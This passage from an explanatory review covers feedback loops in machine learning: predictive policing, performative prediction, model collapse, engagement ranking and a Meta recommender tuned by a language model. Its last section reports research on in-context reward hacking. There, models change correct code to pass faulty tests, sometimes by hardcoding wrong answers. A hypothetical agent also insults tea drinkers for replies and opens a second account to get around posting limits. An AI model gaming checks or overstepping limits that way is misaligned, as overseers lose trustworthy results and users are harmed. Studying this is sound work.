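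The doubling supports part of the runaway feedback account, since officers did make more arrests where the algorithm sent them. But a runaway loop also requires those arrests to return to the algorithm as data, and in this trial they did not. The algorithm learned only from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, and police hear about most of these crimes when a victim calls. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for a system that uses arrests, or offences that police pursue at their discretion.

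Even with a system that learned from arrests, this trial might not have revealed a runaway feedback loop. The algorithm retrained every day on the previous 365 days of records, and no division took part for more than 239 days, so much of the data always came from before the trial. Crimes recorded on the analysts' days also went into the same database, which the analysts used too, so distorted records could have affected both the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps.

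The arrest figures also depend on the choice of comparison. They show that the software did no worse than analysts who were already studying crime maps, which is how The Markup reads them. If those maps already sent police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, both methods could produce the same biased pattern of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell from their analysis whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

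### Newer simulations and missing records

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with the older method of hot-spot policing, in which a department maps recent crime and patrols the densest areas. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. PredPol's patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods, relative to crime, in all eight. Patrols based on hot-spot maps of the past month did the same in six, so a feedback loop can arise without machine learning. PredPol was more accurate in seven of the eight and usually fairer on average, but its fairness tended to worsen faster.

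The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, as critics of predictive policing would expect, but in most scenarios they shifted towards White neighbourhoods when it used all recorded crime. In some runs the racial gap narrowed for a time, because patrols were heavier in one group's neighbourhoods at the start and then drifted towards the other's.

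These results also depend on strong assumptions. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of Baltimore's crimes, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumed that patrols deter nobody. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a method for checking how a system's fairness changes over time, also simulates the policing loop.

The claim that predictive policing creates runaway feedback loops therefore rests on a proof about an urn model and on simulations. None of these studies followed a real police force through repeated rounds of patrolling and retraining and found its forecasts drifting away from actual crime. Writers often omit this limitation. Ensign and colleagues' abstract describes such systems as "empirically shown to be susceptible", which refers to Lum and Isaac's simulation. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender*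 (2019) likewise says researchers have shown runaway loops in predictive policing, without mentioning that they did so in simulations. The mechanism is well understood, and the Los Angeles arrests make its first step credible, but nobody knows how much it has distorted any real department's forecasts.

To find out, an auditor would need a police force's forecasts, its patrol logs and the source of every record in its training data. The Markup, which audited PredPol's actual predictions, noted that the companies had not released their raw data.

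Police forces are still trying new systems. In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot that forecasts crime and helps plan patrols, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report by 24 Канал.

An auditor may not have enough information to check for a feedback loop. Avon and Somerset Police, in England, built at least 23 predictive models, including ones for burglary, missing people and the risk of domestic abuse. Blogspan's *Predictive Policing* (2026), a German summary of an investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates, reports that the auditing firm Eticas found low accuracy throughout. One burglary model's accuracy stayed below 10% for three years. When the force tried to extend its system across five local authorities, it could not agree terms for sharing data and lost the social data it had been getting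 from Bristol. The models then ran mostly on police records, without much of the outside information that might have corrected them. Low accuracy does not prove that there was a feedback loop, and Eticas could not check for one because it could find neither the source code nor a list of the variables the models used.

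## When does repeated retraining run away, and when does it settle?

The urn model of policing ran away when it learned only from what officers discovered, and settled once it also learned from residents' calls. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general condition for when retraining settles.

The distribution map is a function that takes a model's parameters, θ, and returns D(θ), the distribution of data that people will produce once that model is in use. For example, a lender with a strict model will see a different pattern of interest rates and defaults than a lender with a lenient one. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model is in use.

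Retraining then repeats one step:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ),

where the loss is a score for how wrong a prediction is. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation, "risk" being the statistician's word for average loss.

### A stable model may not be the best one

A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would produce.

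A stable forecast doesn't always have the lowest error. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here, a coin comes up heads 70% of the time, plus a fifth of the amount by which a published forecast of heads exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it adds five points and heads then come up 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, even though heads then come up only 77% of the time. The higher forecast is less accurate about the odds, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

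Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, call this second route to a low loss "steering", as opposed to learning. A video site can learn what its visitors like, or it can push them towards habits that are easier to predict. The survey also compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never give its owner a reason to change it. The owner can test for stability by retraining the model and checking whether it changes. Testing for optimality is harder, because those data don't show how people would have responded to a different model.

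When a model has little influence on the data, its stable and optimal versions are close together. The loss for both measures only prediction error, so a lender's model could be optimal even if the lender's own interest rates caused the defaults it predicts.

### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / L.

- **ε, the sensitivity**, is how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the least average distance one would have to shift the points of the first to turn it into the second.
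- **γ, the strong convexity**, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.
- **L, the smoothness**, is a limit on how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. A large L means that a small shift in the data can pull hard on the model. (Perdomo and colleagues write β for this, but β is feedback strength in what follows.)

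Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If εL/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time. If it is 1 or more, this bound no longer guarantees that retraining settles.

One of their counterexamples can be pictured as an app that forecasts congestion on a road, from 0 (clear) to 1 (jammed). If the forecast is below one half, everyone takes the road and it jams; otherwise everyone avoids it and it stays clear. Retraining therefore makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The forecast with the lowest loss is one half, which is still wrong by a half because the road stays clear.

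The jump at one half causes the trouble, because a tiny change in the forecast there reverses the outcome. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if an outcome responds continuously to a published forecast, at least one forecast will come true. But retraining won't necessarily find it.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using records of 18,357 real borrowers. Applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as how many credit lines they had open, to lower their predicted risk of default, but this did not change whether they would repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to alter, but the model kept swinging back and forth when they were easy to alter. Only one setting, ε = 0.01, met the condition in the proof, so a system that fails the condition will not necessarily run away.

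### When the feedback is strong

A guarantee for weak feedback is not much help to a video site, where people mostly watch what the site puts in front of them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is large. In his main example, a site predicts how long a visitor will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. The average watch time is then

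watch time = s + β × prediction,

where s is the stable signal, the part that does not depend on the model, and β is the feedback strength.

At each retraining, the site picks the new prediction that minimises

(new prediction − watch time)² + δ × (new prediction)²,

where δ sets a penalty on large predictions. The slope of this expression is zero when the new prediction equals the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so

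new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

To find where this settles, call both the old and the new prediction f. Then (1 + δ)f = s + βf, which gives

f = s / (1 + δ − β).

Each retraining multiplies the distance from f by β / (1 + δ), so the predictions converge if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With no penalty (δ = 0), β has to be between −1 and 1.

With s = 1, β = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions start 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and keep growing. A penalty of δ = 1 makes them settle at 2. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data, but here the penalty weakens the feedback.

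If β is the same for every video, the settled predictions are all the same multiple of the stable signal, so they put the videos in the same order as that signal. Hardt gives the example of a site where clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality, and retraining still ends up ranking items by quality. A site that needs only the ranking can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. With equal β, this recovers the order however strong the positive feedback is, though stronger feedback makes it take longer.

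### Two videos in the wrong order

Feedback strength probably varies between videos. Viewers search for some videos by name, while others do well mainly when the site plays them automatically. Hardt's equations allow for this variation, and a small example shows what can go wrong.

Video A has a stable signal of 1.0 and a β of 0.5. Video B has a weaker stable signal, 0.8, but responds more to promotion, with a β of 0.7. There is no penalty, and both predictions start at zero.

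| Retraining | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 2nd | 1.500 | 1.360 |
| 3rd | 1.750 | 1.752 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 2.026 |
| 10th | 1.998 | 2.591 |
| Limit | 2.000 | 2.667 |

B overtakes A at the third retraining and stays ahead. The system settles, and its final predictions are correct because people watch B for longer once the site promotes it that heavily. An engineer who checked the predictions against the logs would find no error.

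With a penalty, A settles at 1/(0.5 + δ) and B at 0.8/(0.3 + δ). They tie at δ = 0.5, and any larger penalty ranks A first again. At δ = 1, A settles at 0.67 and B at 0.62, but both predictions are only half the real watch time. That inaccuracy doesn't matter for a ranking, but it would for a site that used the same numbers to price advertisements.

The penalty also has to be large enough to restore the right order. If B's stable signal were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the penalty would have to exceed 3.5. The site can't read s or β directly from its logs, but Hardt shows how to estimate them from successive models.

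His proofs rest on assumptions that a real site would meet only roughly. Most of them assume unlimited data. They also assume that every video keeps at least some audience, much as the repaired urn needed an occasional patrol in every area.

The stable signal is harder to interpret, because it is only the part of watch time that the model doesn't influence. Hardt suggests that it might represent a video's quality, but in Battleship Numberline the stable signal didn't measure learning. Players kept clicking on the enormous submarine whatever score the bandit had given it, so nearly all their play time was stable signal. A penalty can remove the distortion that comes from promotion, but it doesn't make watch time a measure of a video's worth.

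### When models label the data

The same question arises when a model's outputs end up in its own training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, mention that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried their model would be trained on its own translations. In the paper's set-up, people label m new examples in each round and the current model labels another k. All of these are added to the existing dataset, and a new model is trained on the total.

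Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label everyone a nurse, so the next dataset will contain too many nurses. If it instead labels a random two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, it will be wrong more often but will keep the proportions right.

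Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total bias the loop adds is at most

(m + k)/m × c,

where c is the most by which the bias in a newly trained model's answers can differ from the bias in its training data. If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5c. If it labels half, the limit is 2c.

In their experiments, the results depended strongly on the size of c. They first tested a classifier on small pictures, half of them dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and the classifier had become more accurate because it had more data. The second test used photographs of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the human labels were female. The initial model already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80%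 of the labels, and to 95% when it supplied 50%. In activities where most labels were male, the male share also grew.

The third test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One measure was the number of quotation marks in the model's text, a sign of repetition. When the model chose words at random in proportion to their probabilities, leaving out the least likely, the average number rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most likely text overall, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

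Taori and Hashimoto brought the beam-search figure down to 0.8 by training the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data. But memorising also made the model much worse at predicting new text, which measuring only the quotation marks would not have revealed. Its perplexity, a measure on which lower is better, rose from 32 to 599.

### Model collapse

In Taori and Hashimoto's loop, people keep adding labels. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of a model trains mainly on text from the one before. They call the damage that builds up "model collapse". Early on, a model loses rare events, the tails of the distribution. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

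The main cause is that samples are finite. If a sentence makes up one in 1,000 of the originals and a model writes 1,000 new ones, there is a 37% chance that the sentence will not appear, even if the model has learned every frequency perfectly. A model trained only on the new sample will then never produce it, and neither will any later model. After enough generations, only one sentence will be left, and each sentence's chance of being that one equals its original share. Similarly, Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the last, the spread eventually shrinks to zero.

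The urn with equal crime rates also drifted at random, but it settled because it kept every old ball. Here, each generation discards the old data, so the drift never slows down.

The damage can also grow if the model is too simple to represent the data or if the training method fails to find the best fit.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, using text from Wikipedia. Each generation's output replaced the whole training dataset for the next. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance got worse, but the models still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

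The models with the original text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison was not clean. The experiment also generated its text with beam search, the method that had been so unstable for Taori and Hashimoto. Models that sample their words might deteriorate more slowly.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object mainly that developers do not usually throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they point out that Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. They compared retraining on data that was replaced in every round with retraining on data that accumulated, where each new batch of generated text joined the original data and all the earlier batches.

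Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The models got worse with each round when newly generated text replaced the earlier training data, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it was added to that data. The larger dataset alone doesn't explain the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with an equally large set of purely generated text.

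For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they could prove why. If C is the error of the first model, then after n rounds the expected error is

- C × n if each batch replaces the last;
- C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the batches accumulate.

After ten rounds, the first sum is 10C and the second is 1.55C, and the second never exceeds 1.65C. In the second case, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as much as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

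A limitation of the language experiments is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so the "real" data were already synthetic. Accumulation also worked less well for images. In a model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, but losing such details is already an early stage of collapse as Shumailov and colleagues define it.

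### How much human text is enough?

Hardt treats human text as the stable signal in this loop. If 10% of each training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven rounds. The gap still closes if the fresh share shrinks over time, as long as the shares sum to infinity. A share of 1/t in round t is enough, but 1/t² is not.

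Keeping all the old data makes the gap close more slowly. If 10% of each round's additions are fresh, the gap after t rounds falls roughly as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Old data preserve what the first dataset got right, but also its mistakes, which only fresh data can correct.

Hardt's calculation assumes that training itself adds no error. In his model, a system that trained purely on its own unlimited output would stay exactly as it was, so the calculation leaves out the sampling error that drives collapse. Suppose instead that each round adds an error e and that a share p of the data is fresh. Then

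new gap = (1 − p) × old gap + e,

which settles at e/p. With 10% fresh data, the gap settles at ten times the error of a single round. This is the same multiplier as in Taori and Hashimoto's limit, where (m + k)/m is one divided by the human share. If e grows as the model gets worse, the gap may not settle at all.

Recent work on diffusion models, the kind that generates most AI images, suggests that 10% fresh data can be too little. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly retrained one on an artificial dataset with known properties. With 10% fresh data, its samples spread further from the truth in every round. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) likewise concludes, from a theoretical analysis, that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work had implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025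 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain technical conditions.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies of mixed data found effects ranging from serious harm to a benefit, depending on the setting. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical model of learners who train on each other's output settles on a structured dataset instead of degrading. The model is linear, and the paper describes extending it to more realistic networks as work still to be done.

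Some of the disagreement comes from using different tests. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error can stay within bounds and still stop falling as the dataset grows. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test than bounded error, comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. This test is more useful for a developer deciding whether to pay for human writing.

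The experiments described here used small models or artificial data, so they do not show how much of a leading language model's training data needs to be human-written. Developers would also have trouble measuring that share in their own data. Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could track generated text at scale, and even a newly scraped web page may be machine-generated.

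## What have engagement-driven recommendation systems done to users and content?

A language model that trains on its own output changes the text its successors learn from. A social media feed can have a similar effect through the people who write posts, because they can see which posts it ranks highly.

### Once around the feed

Take a woman who follows gardeners, old friends and a few politicians. One trip around the loop goes like this:

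1. The site collects recent posts, and a model predicts how likely she is to react to each one.
2. The site puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. One is a politician's jibe about people who vote as she does.
3. She writes an angry reply.
4. The log records a reply.
5. Engineers retrain the model on the log, which now counts her as someone who engages with that politician.
6. The politician notices that the jibe did better than his post about bus timetables, and writes another.

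Suppose a politician's jibe annoys a user and she replies to it. The feedback loop can distort the data, since the log contains her reply but not her annoyance, and has nothing about posts she never saw. It can change her tastes, if she starts following more politicians or thinks worse of the other party. It can also change what people make, if the politician responds by writing more jibes. Better logging might correct the data, but it wouldn't undo the changes to her tastes or to what people make.

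### What people click and what they want

In a 2018 column for Columbia University, Chris Wiggins quotes former Google engineer Guillaume Chaslot as saying that at YouTube "watch time was the priority" and everything else counted as a distraction. Twitter used a broader proxy in April 2023, when its model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

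In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

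The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the median chronological tweet to the 68th percentile. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, since happy users presumably come back, but readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey.

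When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so an engineer looking only at the log would have concluded that the ranking worked.

These results cover two weeks on one platform, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The results show a gap, mainly in politics, between what participants engaged with and what they said they wanted. The study did not establish whether the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone's opinions.

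### Changing one person's feed

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election, run with the platforms' owner, Meta. The researchers looked for lasting changes by giving some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly, including affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other).

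*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users in which some saw less content from sources that shared their politics. This did not change their polarisation either. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or political advertisements also found no effect on polarisation.

A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests one reason. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

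Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithmic feed off did not move opinions back. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

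The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched it on. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so their chronological feeds don't show what they would have seen if they had never used it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this also affects their comparison.

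It could explain the results on Meta's platforms too, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test that. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence for reasons the researchers could not measure.

Other researchers have changed which posts the ranking favours instead of turning it off. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds on X. After ten days with fewer such posts near the top, participants felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale.

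Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension rearranged, replaced or added posts using one of five methods. One method promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

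Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one, also on a 100-point scale. Across all five methods, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-run growth in the United States of about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. The wider index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. They found no significant effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for partisan violence.

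The evidence for even this small effect is not conclusive. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests would produce at least one result at the same level of significance (p < 0.05) about 40% of the time even if there were no real effects. The evidence is stronger because all five methods gave results in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had also found less hostility towards the other party. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the effect of changing someone's whole feed could be larger.

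### What people learn to post

Experiments like these barely change writers' incentives. Facebook changed them for everyone in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of helping people find relevant content. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but that the time would be better spent.

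The *Wall Street Journal* published Facebook's scoring system in September 2021, based on internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the two people interacting were. Before that adjustment, ten substantial comments counted for as much as 300 likes, even if the commenters were arguing.

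Facebook's staff found that its new ranking was rewarding outrage. Political parties in Europe told them that they had changed what they posted because of it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. This is a clear example of ranking affecting what producers post, though the evidence is the party's own account of its motives, and parties have other reasons to attack each other.

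Facebook made some corrections. In 2020, it reduced the boost it gave to posts about politics and health when its model predicted that long chains of people would reshare them. The *Journal* reported, from an employee's notes, that Zuckerberg resisted extending this to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, the new proxy. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that Facebook had also cut the value of the "angry" emoji, once worth five likes, to zero. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

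Facebook questioned its old measure and replaced it, which is double-loop learning. But comments were still a proxy for meaningful contact, and arguments could produce them too.

A 2026 simulation shows how writers' adaptation can weaken a ranking even if nobody retrains it. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, studied documents competing for the attention of a language model that ranks sources, as websites now do when they want chatbots to cite them. Each of its 20 rounds had four steps:

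1. One language model ranks the documents that could answer each query.
2. A simple statistical model picks the five features that best distinguish the top 10% of documents from the rest. It chooses from 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of citations.
3. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the remaining documents to resemble the winners on those five features, with instructions to leave the facts alone.
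4. At every fifth round, a third language model scores each document for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The rewriting step was designed to make the documents more like the winners. The researchers wanted to know whether resembling a winner would remain a sign of quality. In all six subject areas, from shopping to news, the correlation between resemblance and quality was lower after 20 rounds, by 0.068 on average. When the researchers rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation fell much less or not at all in the three areas they tested.

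The ranking had become a worse guide to document quality, although quality had not generally fallen. It changed little in several areas and rose in retail. This resembles Majka and El-Mhamdi's "benign" case, in which a falling correlation between the proxy and the goal does not mean worse results on the goal. The simulated writers had unusually clear information about what the ranker favoured, and 25 features can't capture everything that makes a document good.

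### What an experiment on individuals leaves out

Suppose that 20% of posts on a site were angry before it began ranking by engagement, and that writers have since learned to make 30% of them angry. The ranking selects from these posts and produces a feed that is 36% angry. If a researcher gives some users an unranked feed, she compares 36% with 30% and finds a difference of six percentage points. The total change since ranking began is 16 points, but her comparison leaves out the ten points due to the change in what writers post, because both groups read posts by the same writers.

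Hardt's watch-time equation has the same limitation when its stable signal stays fixed, because creators can change the content available to watch. An experiment on individuals also misses most of the effects that spread between friends. If a calmer feed leads a participant to share calmer posts, most people who see those posts are outside the experiment.

Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argued after the 2020 experiments that survey measures of stable attitudes generally do not change in response to short-term changes in a product. It also called the chronological feed a poor baseline, since people liked its content less and saw more untrustworthy posts there. Finding that one alternative is no better than the existing ranking therefore does not show that the existing ranking is harmless.

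But the gap is not evidence of harm either, because the missing effect could raise or lower anger. Only evidence about writers can show which. Suppose writers found anger unrewarding and reduced it from 20% of posts to 15%, while the ranking raised the share that users saw to 18%. In the same experiment, ranking would appear to make feeds three percentage points angrier, although they were two points calmer than before ranking began.

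Stray and colleagues expect that their methods would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. Facebook's experience makes this plausible, but Stray and colleagues' experiment could not estimate the effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to studying the feedback loop. It combines a simulation with a controlled experiment, and reports that rewarding engagement in a personalised ranking makes audiences more polarised. A controlled experiment can follow the whole loop, but it can't reproduce the habits people form over years on a real platform.

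### Asking people what they want

One remedy is to ask a small sample of users whether they wanted to see a post, train a model to predict the answers, and add the predicted answer to each post's engagement score. The woman who replied angrily to the politician could then say that she would rather have seen the gardeners.

Milli and colleagues simulated a simple feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's own feed.

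However, the feed ranked by users' stated wishes was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own group, but about as much towards the opposing group. Ranking by stated wishes may therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers ranked less hostile tweets first among those that users wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

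Nobody used these feeds, and they drew on a narrow set of tweets. About half of the tweets came from Twitter's own ranking, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. On a real site, people answer surveys far less often than they click, so most of the scores would have to come from a model's predictions of their answers, which are another proxy.

A site can also judge the posts themselves, as Stray and colleagues did, and their experiment gives some idea of how this affects the time people spend there. Across the five methods, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Losing twenty seconds a day per person is a small change, but it might matter to a company with billions of users. The increase on X suggests that at least one platform could have been getting more of people's time.

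Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. An index of those experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of adding news and showing posts that challenged political stereotypes. Adding news also produced one of the two clearest falls in polarisation, so people may dislike a change that makes them less hostile. The other clear fall in polarisation came from promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones, which did not make users' experiences significantly worse.

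A third option is to let users choose how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Community Notes uses a different signal, adding context to posts on X when people who usually disagree agree that the context is helpful.

### A language model that tunes the recommender

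The choice of measure matters more as companies automate the work of optimising it. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Meta, describes a language model that adjusts a live video recommender. The recommender finds candidate videos through several sources, each with a share of a fixed budget. Engineers usually set these shares by hand and seldom revise them.

Every three days, the language model receives counts of how many videos each source supplied and how many of them people watched, along with a record of its last three rounds of changes and their measured effects. It then proposes new shares for the sources, and a separate program adjusts them if they exceed the budget. An A/B test measures the result, which is added to the record for the next round. The language model is never retrained, so it can use the test results from earlier rounds only through this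 record.

Its first proposal slightly increased watch time. The second went too far and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, a test on millions of users found 0.15% more watch time and 0.16% more viewing sessions, at no extra serving cost. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.15% is about five seconds a day. New users with little viewing history had 0.23% more sessions once the model could set separate shares for them.

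On a second Meta service, the same system cut computing costs by millions of dollars a year without significantly changing engagement. Azhar and colleagues estimate that the language model cost tens of dollars to run in each deployment and reduced a tuning cycle from several weeks of an engineer's work to a few days.

Azhar and colleagues do not report whether people were more satisfied with what they watched, or whether video makers changed what they produced. The loop corrects only the mistakes that show up in engagement or cost. This is single-loop learning, and it would work as quickly on a poor proxy as on a good one. Meta chooses the system's objective, so it could use a survey-based measure instead. For now, people supervise the system's decisions, but Azhar and colleagues plan to gradually replace that supervision with automatic limits for spending, the size of changes and safety.

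## How do loops form when language models learn from their users?

A chatbot can respond to the results of its earlier outputs without retraining, like the language model that tunes Meta's video recommender. Many chatbots are also part of a slower loop, in which people rate the answers and the developer uses those ratings to train the next model.

In the slow loop, ratings change the model's parameters, so they affect everyone who uses the next version. In the fast loop, the parameters stay fixed and only the text the model reads changes, as its earlier outputs and the responses to them are added. That text usually disappears when the task ends. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds a case in between, where a saved prompt that somebody keeps revising can carry a mistake from one task to the next without retraining.

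### Feedback within a task

Suppose a café asks an AI agent to write posts that get as many replies as possible. The agent's post about a new coffee gets three replies. The agent rewrites it as an insult to tea drinkers, and the new version gets 300. Here the agent has refined its output. It could also refine its policy, the way it goes about the task. For example, if the site limits how often one account can post, the agent might open a second account.

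Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. The model gets better at whatever the feedback measures and worse at what people wanted from the task, even though its parameters never change. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to several 2024 papers, including Pan and co-authors' *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*.

Chen and colleagues looked for it in more recent models by giving them programming problems with some faulty tests. A model writes a program, is shown one test that the program failed, and tries again. In one example, the first program was correct. It passed all 16 hidden tests and failed only the two public tests whose expected answers were wrong. When shown one of those two tests, the model changed its program to pass it, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests.

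Both open-weight and proprietary models abandoned correct programs in this way, sometimes by writing the wrong answer into the code. When Chen and colleagues included faulty tests when training two smaller models, the problem became less common but did not go away.

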